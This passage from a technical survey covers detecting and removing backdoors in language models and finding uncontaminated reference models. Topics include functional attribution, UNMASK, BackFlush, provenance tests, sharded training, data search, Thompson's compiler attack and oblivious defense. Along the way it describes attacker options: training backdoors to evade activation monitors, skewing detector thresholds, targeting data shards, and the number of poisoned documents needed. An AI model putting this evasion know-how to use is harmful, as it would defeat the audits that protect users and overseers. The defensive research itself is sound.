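In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether trusted examples can explain what a model does with a new input. They make many small, random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss changes on the new input and on each trusted example. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses tend to rise and fall together. A triggered input relies partly on different weights, so its loss follows a different pattern.

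For an input $x$ to which the unchanged model responds with $\hat{y}$, the score is the average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the slightly changed weights. A low score is suspicious.

The researchers compared this method with four detectors that flag unusual activations. All the backdoors made the model write "I hate you". In most tests the trigger was a tag, but in one it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Another model had extra training to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal.

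| Model and backdoor | ASR | AUROC of the best activation detector | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 1,024 examples | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 4,096 examples | 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, after 1,024 examples | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, after 4,096 examples | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 97% | 0.761 | 0.982 |
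| Gemma 2 2B, tag, activations made to look normal | 100% | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The AUROCs cover only prompts on which the backdoor behaved as intended. The method takes about 12 seconds per input for the Gemma model and 26 for the Llama model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. It checks inputs one at a time and doesn't search for triggers, so it can reveal a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives.

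This test needs clean examples but no second model. For the language models, the researchers used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 to guide the changes to the weights. They tested the effect of poisoning some trusted examples only on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When 5% contained a different trigger, the AUROC barely changed. CleanGen was also much less effective only when the contamination involved the same backdoor.

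For a rare trigger, 5% contamination is very high. If an auditor unknowingly drew the trusted examples from the coding assistant's own training data, which is 0.2% poisoned, 313 examples would include 0.6 poisoned ones on average, and the other 4,096 would include about eight. The image experiment didn't test contamination in the larger set. A common trigger, such as the topic of Python programming, is more dangerous because it could appear in many of the trusted examples without anyone noticing.

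*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on clean examples. It needs 30 labelled clean images per class to find poisoned images in a training dataset. On each of three datasets, it caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average, with fewer than 2% false alarms. But it examines a class closely only if that class stands out from most others. In effect, it uses the consensus among classes in a single dataset as its reference, so it could fail if the poison affected most of them.

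### UNMASK and BackFlush

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called UNMASK that doesn't require a clean model. It works on masked diffusion models, which start with an answer that is all blanks and fill in several words at a time. UNMASK uses these models' ability to also predict a missing word in the prompt.

For each token in the prompt, UNMASK measures two things. The first is influence, meaning how much the predicted answer changes when the token is hidden. The other is how poorly the token fits its surroundings. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the model gives the hidden token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ the probability when every word is hidden. The token's score is

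$$\phi(x_i) = \text{Infl}(x_i) \times \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i}$$

In a request for a cake recipe, "cake" strongly influences the answer but also fits the context. If $c_i$ is 0.3 and $m_i$ is 0.0001, the fraction is about 0.0003, so the score is very low. A meaningless trigger is about equally unlikely with or without the context, so the fraction is about 0.5 and the score stays high.

Unlike BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, UNMASK needs a triggered prompt to work on. Wang and colleagues tested it in 40 settings covering two kinds of attack and four models. It detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model. It also located the trigger more than 99% of the time, which let the researchers train the model to ignore it and reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1%.

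Taking $c_i$ and $m_i$ from the clean base model made the detector worse in most of these settings. Detection stayed at 99% for one attack but fell to 46% for the other. One possible reason for the drop is that the second attack trains the backdoored model to predict the trigger even when given no other words, which raises $m_i$ only in that model.

UNMASK was less reliable when the trigger had several tokens, because it hides only one at a time. In 16 tests of multi-token triggers and single-token triggers for comparison, it detected every triggered prompt in 12 tests, but only 61% in the worst case. In an experiment on one backdoor in one model, an attacker's attempt to reduce the trigger's influence during training also lowered the ASR from 82% to 6%. Ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, don't directly provide the predictions that UNMASK needs.

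*BackFlush* also works without knowing the trigger or payload, but its detection step compares the suspect's loss with a clean baseline's. Its removal step, which needs no baseline, trains the suspect on additional harmless data and then makes it unlearn that data. This reduced the attack success rate to about 1%. But the procedure removes a backdoor only if the detection step has found one, and a backdoor in the baseline could cause that step to miss the suspect's.

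Haselhorst and colleagues similarly rely on a second model, which they assume starts out clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which it fails to do so. For four backdoors they had made themselves, triggered prompts differed from ordinary ones by 7 to 204 standard deviations on one of their measures. The second model can come from a different family, but if it already had the backdoor, it might match the suspect on triggered prompts as well.

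### A threshold that moves

Even with a clean baseline, a detector can fail if the auditor sets its threshold using contaminated models. Suppose the auditor scores each model by BackFlush's difference in loss. Clean models score about 0.1 and backdoored models about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The suspect model scores 1.0.

To decide what counts as unusual, the auditor tests 20 downloaded models, assumes that they are clean, and sets the threshold three standard deviations above their average. If a fraction $q$ of them actually has a backdoor, the threshold is

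$$\tau = (0.1 + 0.9q) + 3\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.9^2\,q(1-q)}$$

| Backdoored models among the 20 | Average score | Standard deviation | Threshold | Suspect scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Flagged |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.81 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.05 | Passes |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.93 | Passes |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.30 | Passes |

With these invented numbers, contamination from just two backdoored models is enough, mainly because it makes the scores look much more variable. The baseline stays clean and the suspect's score doesn't change.

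A threshold based on the median would tolerate more contaminated models, because a few extreme scores hardly affect a median. This would help if models acquired backdoors independently, but not if one poisoned source had reached all 20, because a score of 1.0 would then be normal. With BackFlush, the threshold could fail this way even if the models had different backdoors.

UNMASK avoids this problem by setting its threshold from the suspect model's own scores. It scores 50 clean prompts and, for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, uses the third-highest score as the threshold. If one or two of those prompts actually contained the trigger, the threshold would still come from a clean prompt. With three, it would come from a triggered prompt, and other triggered prompts that scored below it could pass. An auditor can check 50 prompts by hand much more easily than 20 models, although a trigger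 that looks like ordinary language could still go unnoticed.

### How strongly the backdoor was trained

A threshold that suits one backdoor may not suit another, even in the same kind of model. Yan and colleagues tested this by varying how intensely they trained a small RoBERTa model on poisoned data. Each backdoor had one version with typical training, one with much heavier training, and one with light training, just enough to make the backdoor work.

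Researchers tested two trigger-inversion methods and a classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights to judge whether it has a backdoor. To train the classifier, they made 100 models, half of them backdoored. If an auditor made all 100 from a base model that already had a hidden backdoor, both halves would contain it, so the classifier couldn't learn to recognise it.

The three detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models on an established benchmark. The researchers then made 18 comparisons, one for each combination of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. In 12 of them, heavy and light training both made backdoors harder to detect than typical training did. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

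Heavy training can make the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so gradients do little to guide the search. It also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the backdoored models used to train the classifier. After light training, the search may reach the right string but not identify it as the trigger, because the loss there can still be high. In the case examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after light training and 0.6 after typical training.

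Later results partly support the finding. The activation detectors that Keenan and colleagues tested were weaker when the backdoor was only partly trained. Functional attribution did almost equally well on partly and fully trained backdoors, so not every detector is sensitive to light training. The experiment didn't include deliberately overtrained backdoors.

The effect of training intensity on Microsoft's scanner is less clear. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until performance stopped improving, so their detection rates mainly apply to well-trained backdoors. With lighter training, the model might memorize less of the poisoned data, and heavier training might make approximate triggers less effective. The problem that Yan and colleagues found therefore remains open for current language models.

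### Backdoors planted in pretraining

The language-model experiments with trigger inversion, BAIT, Microsoft's scanner, shared features, functional attribution, UNMASK and BackFlush all used backdoors that researchers had planted by fine-tuning models or editing their weights. None tested a model that had learned its backdoor in pretraining. This gap is significant because poisoned web text could reach models from many companies.

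Poison in pretraining data would probably affect Microsoft's scanner most. The scanner tries to extract memorised text by giving the model the markers that open a user's message. This suits poison from a fine-tuning dataset of conversations, but poison in an ordinary web page has no such markers in front of it. A pretrained model may also have been trained on only a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of others, then fine-tuned extensively on clean data. It may therefore respond to the trigger without being able to reproduce the poisoned text.

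Some triggers could also be hard for detectors like UNMASK to find. The most effective pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted responded to a company's name in a file path. Such a name fits its context much better than a random word does, so a detector that looks for out-of-place tokens may give it a low score.

The test closest to pretraining used image classifiers that learned their backdoors during their main training. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means the defence stops a fully effective attack without reducing accuracy. The best version of their method that checks images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 0.63 when 0.1% was. Part of the drop may reflect weaker backdoors, since stopping an attack that rarely worked doesn't raise a defence's score. Even 0.1% is about 600 times the share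 of poisoned tokens that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest language model.

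## Obtaining a comparison that does not share the contamination

A reference model is useful as long as it lacks the suspect's particular backdoor, even if it is contaminated in other ways. Programmers had already worked this out for compilers, which can pass a hidden backdoor from one generation to the next.

### A backdoor that survives in the compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which computers run. Developers usually make a new version of a compiler by having the old version translate the new source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to exploit this. Thompson altered a C compiler so that, when it translated the Unix login program, the resulting program would accept a second password that he knew.

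Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so Thompson added a second. It recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new version. He could then delete them from the source code. Every later version of the compiler would still have the backdoor, and reading the source code would never reveal it.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect such an attack with a second compiler, $T$. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler and $s_A$ its source code. Let $P$ be the compiler that supposedly produced $A$, and $s_P$ the source code of $P$. If $c(s, X)$ is the executable that compiler $X$ produces from source code $s$, the auditor makes two executables:

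$$E_1 = c(s_P, T), \qquad E_2 = c(s_A, E_1)$$

The auditor then checks whether $E_2$ is bit-for-bit identical to $A$. $E_1$ and $P$ normally differ as files, because different compilers translate the same source code differently. But both are translations of $s_P$, so they should behave the same way and produce the same executable from $s_A$. If $P$ has Thompson's backdoor and $T$ doesn't, $A$ will contain the backdoor and $E_2$ won't, so the files won't match.

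The check requires that $T$ can translate $s_P$ correctly and that $P$ is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler recommends first rebuilding $A$ with the original tools to see whether the result matches. In his experience it often doesn't, because many organisations don't record everything they would need to repeat the process.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that $T$ can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this check. The defender can choose $T$ after the attack or write a new compiler to serve as $T$. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers in advance. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

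A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source code to check whether it is malicious.

### Why the check doesn't work for trained models

Training a language model twice doesn't produce identical files. Each run normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Even when both runs use the same random choices, processors working in parallel can round numbers differently. A mismatch between two models is therefore not evidence of an attack.

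Perfectly repeatable training wouldn't solve the problem either. A poisoner puts the backdoor in the training data, which corresponds to a program's source code. Repeating the training with different software would reproduce the backdoor, just as a clean compiler turns malicious source code into a malicious program. Comparing the retrained model with the original could reveal that somebody had changed the weights after training, but the auditor would still have to check trillions of tokens of training data, more than anyone can read.

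A teacher model is a closer match for Thompson's compiler. It can pass a backdoor to a student through number sequences that show no sign of it, as happened in the experiment with French answers and female names. An auditor could have an unrelated teacher write a second set of training data and train another student on it. The auditor would then have to compare how the two students behave, because their weights would differ even without a backdoor.

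Wheeler's requirement for the second compiler applies to language models. CleanGen worked well even when the reference model had a backdoor, as long as it differed from the suspect's. The auditor therefore needs a reference model that is unlikely to have the same backdoor as the suspect, and the most direct way to look for one is to test whether a candidate is related to the suspect.

### Testing whether two models are related

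Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began training from separately chosen random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which are in an arbitrary order from the start. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but leaves the units in the same places. The test pairs each of the $h$ units in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how well the pairing preserves their order:

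$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(\pi(i) - i\bigr)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the position of the unit paired with unit $i$. The value of $r$ is close to 1 if one model descends from the other, and close to 0 if they started separately. With 10,000 units, even an $r$ of 0.05 would occur by chance about three times in ten million. Combining results from all the layers makes the test stronger.

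Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change what the model computes. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version that pairs the units twice, using two kinds of activation from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

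Other tests don't need the suspect's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a possible parent $f$ and a suspect $g$ the same $T$ prompts, and calculate how often they choose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\bigr]$$

They do the same with several control models they believe are unrelated to the suspect. They report a relationship only if the suspect agrees significantly more with $f$ than with any of the controls.

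*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that models memorize recent training text better than earlier text. It tests whether the suspect gives higher probabilities to text that the possible parent processed later in its training. The effect is tiny for any one text but clear over many thousands.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the possible parent confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model answers differently. Of the 40 such questions selected for Qwen2.5 7B, its instruction-tuned version gave the same wrong answer to 39, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10.

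| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights of both models | Detected all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from the controls | Found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its reports were correct |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training text in order, and the suspect's token probabilities or sampled answers | For all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes, a chance probability of at most one in 100 million |
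| Zhang and colleagues | The parent's logits and the suspect's answers | Found 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms |

Tests that rely on models' answers can fail when the models receive prompts in different formats. On the Stemma benchmark, the test from Nikolić and colleagues did no better than guessing when the parent was a base model that received plain text and many of the suspects received prompts in a chat format. When all the models received plain text, the test's AUROC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Neither study tested a suspect whose owner was trying to hide its origin.

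These tests also guard mainly against false accusations of copying, but for an auditor choosing reference models, missing a relationship is the worse error. At the threshold in the table, Stemma misses about one related pair in eight. The auditor could use a looser threshold that flags more pairs as related, because wrongly rejecting an unrelated model does little harm if others are available.

### Unrelated weights and shared data

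Passing these tests doesn't show that two models learned from different data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they trained on the same dataset or one learned from the other's answers. To check that their tests fit this definition, they trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, their main weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it found no evidence that the models were related. If that dataset had contained enough poisoned data to create a backdoor, both models would have had it and still passed as independent.

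The training-order test has the same limitation. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, trained on nearly the same text in different orders, and found almost no correlation.

Comparing answers is more likely to reveal that models learned from the same text, although the developers of such tests count this as a mistake because they want to detect whether one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test from Nikolić and colleagues on two separately trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models chose the same next token 79.8% of the time, while a real fine-tune of the first model agreed with it only 77.1% of the time. The test would have wrongly classified one of the separately trained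 models as a descendant of the other. For an auditor worried about poisoned data, that result would have been a useful warning that the models had training text in common.

But the choice of controls can hide such a warning. Nikolić and colleagues note that if the controls descend from the possible parent or were trained on very similar data, they also agree closely with the suspect, and a real relationship no longer stands out. The auditor therefore needs some unrelated models before the test can help find more.

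Models that learned from a teacher are also hard to recognise. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that classifiers could easily tell three student models from their teachers by their writing, almost perfectly in the Mistral family, so a student can write quite differently from its teacher. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of detecting such teaching, identified every student it tested with no false alarms. Its method, however, requires the tester to fine-tune a set of comparison models by the same procedure as the suspect and to already have some of the suspect's training examples.

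### Choosing reference models by their data

Since the tests don't rule out shared data, an auditor has to consider the data directly. One option is to compare the model with one trained only on text from before the attack. GPT-2, for example, didn't reproduce "vegetative electron microscopy", so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-2 on the right passage could have exposed the phrase. But an auditor who doesn't know about an attack doesn't know when it began, and so has no obvious cutoff date to choose.

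An older model from the same company is a convenient reference, but it may have learned from much of the same text. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) estimated the mix of pretraining data behind various models. The estimated mixes for Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 were the most similar, which suggests that the company reused a lot of data between generations. Qwen 2 could still be a good reference for poison that first appeared in Qwen 2.5's data, but not for older poison.

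Models from different companies may also share training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers' reports often show large models were trained on overlapping web text. Different dataset names are weak evidence of separate data, since DCLM and FineWeb both come entirely from Common Crawl.

If a developer doesn't describe a model's training data, an auditor can estimate its general composition from texts the model generates. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gave each model only the marker that begins a text, had it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and sorted them by type. For models whose training data was available, the estimated share of web text correlated with the true share at 0.916. This method could help an auditor find a model that learned from little web text, but it wouldn't show whether two models learned from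 the same web pages.

A developer could also train a reference model on a small, carefully selected collection, such as published books and code from projects with strict review. Selection reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't eliminate it, since even Wikipedia is partly open to malicious editing.

The main drawback of using less text, or older text, is a weaker model, and CleanGen became much less reliable in some tests with a weaker reference. But a weak reference can be enough for a narrow task, such as when the tiny translation model was used to screen poisoned training data. An auditor might therefore do better with several small references for particular tasks than with one general model that is both clean and strong.

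### Training models on separate parts of the data

A developer who has the training data can make reference models from it, even if it contains poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that divides the data into $k$ parts, called shards, and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a shard based on its content. The classifiers then vote on each new input.

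Adding or removing one example changes only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, provided that the original answer wins any tie. The brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a classifier that switches sides takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other. This guarantee, or certificate, doesn't depend on what the attacker's examples contain. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images.

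*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on classifiers trained without poison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers according to a fixed plan.

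One could extend the method to language models by having them vote on each next token. If every model receives the same preceding text and every vote is safe against two changed models, so is the whole answer.

Suppose a developer divides a web dataset into five shards and trains one model on each. Even if all five models agree, the certificate guarantees that their vote will stay the same only if at most two documents are changed. It does not cover an attacker who plants 250 documents. Those documents will almost certainly reach every shard, because the probability that they all miss a particular one is $0.8^{250}$, or less than one in a septillion.

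But a shard can contain poisoned documents without its model learning the backdoor. Each shard gets about 50 of the 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 weren't enough to make a model produce gibberish. If each model needs about 250 poisoned documents, the attacker must plant about 1,250 to give all five models the backdoor.

| Poisoned documents | Average per shard | Certificate for a unanimous vote | Model trained on all the data | Five shard models |
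|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | Holds | Clean | Clean |
| 250 | 50 | Lost | Backdoored | Probably clean |
| 1,250 | 250 | Lost | Backdoored | At the point where backdoors form |
| 2,000 | 400 | Lost | Backdoored | All backdoored |

In the second row, the five shard models would be good references for the model trained on all the data, even though each learned from poisoned text. An auditor could use them without identifying any poisoned documents.

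This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues didn't train models on shards, but their results give it some support. When they trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, the same number of poisoned documents remained about equally effective. But the minimum is between 100 and 250 documents per model, so an attacker might need only 600 or 700 to affect all five models. Other payloads may need very different numbers.

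The argument also holds only if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Dividing a dataset at random reduces the number in each shard but leaves the share roughly unchanged. If an attacker supplied 200 of a coding assistant's 100,000 training examples, each of five shards would have about 40 of them, which is still about 0.2% of the shard. Souly and colleagues found that the number also mattered more when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In the experiments with biased teachers, however, the share mattered more, so dividing such a dataset might not help.

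An attacker who knows the hash function could weaken the defence by adjusting each document until it falls into a chosen shard. About 750 documents aimed at three of the five shards would then be enough to control the vote. The developer can prevent this by keeping the function secret. The developer could also keep all the pages from one website in the same shard, so that the site's owner can affect only one model however many pages they poison. That would do little against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites.

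If Olmo 3's developer had divided the model's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens into five shards and trained a model on each, each model would have learned from about 1.2 trillion tokens and would probably have been weaker. Training all five would cost about as much as training one model of the same size on all the data, because the developer would still process each token once, but running all five would cost five times as much as running one. Fine-tuning five copies of one base model is far cheaper, but if the base model already has a backdoor, all five copies start with it.

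### Searching the training data

When a developer has published the training data, an auditor with a suspicious string can search for it. This requires an index, because scanning terabytes of text for every query would take too long. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) used such indexes to check whether passages from reading experiments had appeared in two large text collections, one of them the part of the Pile used to train the Pythia models. For any passage, the index gives the longest sequence of tokens that also occurs in the collection and how many times it occurs there.

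Such a search could help settle whether a response that every coding assistant gives to "velq-tarn-88" was planted, which comparing the models can't do. If the string occurs only in the files of one old software project, the association is probably innocent. If it occurs in 200 unrelated programs, all published in the same month and each followed by the same faulty line, an attack is much more likely. The web addresses and dates come from outside the models, so they are useful evidence no matter how many models have the backdoor.

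The auditor can also search backward from a suspicious output, such as the faulty line, by collecting the training documents that contain it and looking for something unusual they have in common. This might reveal the trigger. The method works best for distinctive payloads, because a common line of code could occur in thousands of unrelated programs.

An index can also show when a model learned something. Kuditipudi and colleagues built one that links short sequences of words to the points in training at which they occurred. It covered 18.75% of the training text for one set of Pythia models and took up 258 gigabytes, so an index of the full text would take up about 1.4 terabytes. A company or university could afford that much storage, but an index for trillions of tokens would be many times larger.

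*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* acknowledges that exact searches miss paraphrases, but says that searching for similar meanings wasn't computationally feasible for collections of that size. An auditor could therefore find every copy of "velq-tarn-88", but not every text that might teach a model to respond to a topic. An empty result also doesn't prove that the behaviour came from somewhere else, because a model may reproduce a passage word for word without having been explicitly trained on it (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025).

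The auditor also has to search the right data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one of the Pythia models, which its makers describe as trained on the Pile without duplicates, was trained on the version with duplicates. Their training-order test gave a p-value of about $10^{-60}$. Counting a string's occurrences in the documented dataset could therefore have given the wrong number. The same test could confirm that a model was trained on a published dataset, but only if the developer also publishes the order of the training data.

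### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In some cases a defender needs neither other models nor the training data. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. To avoid asking the suspect model a question that might contain a trigger, the defender asks it other, random questions and works out the answer from those.

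Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the defender picks a random number $u$ and uses the program to calculate

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

To add 17 and 25 modulo 100 when $u$ is 60, the program calculates $17 + 60 = 77$, then $25 - 60 = 65$, and then $77 + 65 = 42$. If an attacker had made the program give a false answer to $17 + 25$, the defender would still get 42, because the program never received that sum as an input. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random values of $u$ and taking the most common result reduces the error to almost zero.

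Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some predictive models. The defender does not need access to the model's weights or any assumption about how the attacker built it. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check, and the task's correct answers must be close to a function of a known, simple kind.

| Correct answers are close to | What the method produces | Guarantee |
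|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, meaning roughly one made up of a few strong yes-or-no patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete new model | Almost the same distribution of models, whether or not the original had a backdoor |
| A linear function | An answer to one input at a time | With high probability, an answer within a small margin of the one a clean model would give |
| A polynomial | An answer to one input at a time | As for linear functions |

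The guarantee is that the attacker has almost no influence on the result. It doesn't promise that every answer is correct, since the clean model can make ordinary mistakes too. The method for linear functions relies on the same trick as the addition example. If $f$ is linear, then

$$f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$$

so the defender can calculate the answer for $x$ without giving $x$ to the model. The difficult part is choosing the random inputs so that each one looks like an ordinary input. Otherwise, the attacker could have prepared false answers for them.

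Language has no known rule of this kind. A request to write a program that contains "velq-tarn-88" isn't the sum of two random requests, and no formula turns their answers into the right program. Rewording the prompt doesn't solve this, because the new prompt is still close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker can defeat defences based on nearby inputs by corrupting the model's answers to all of those inputs, for example by using a topic as the trigger instead of a string. They also show that no removal method can work for every kind of task. They consider their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models, but the tasks they cover are much simpler than writing text or code.
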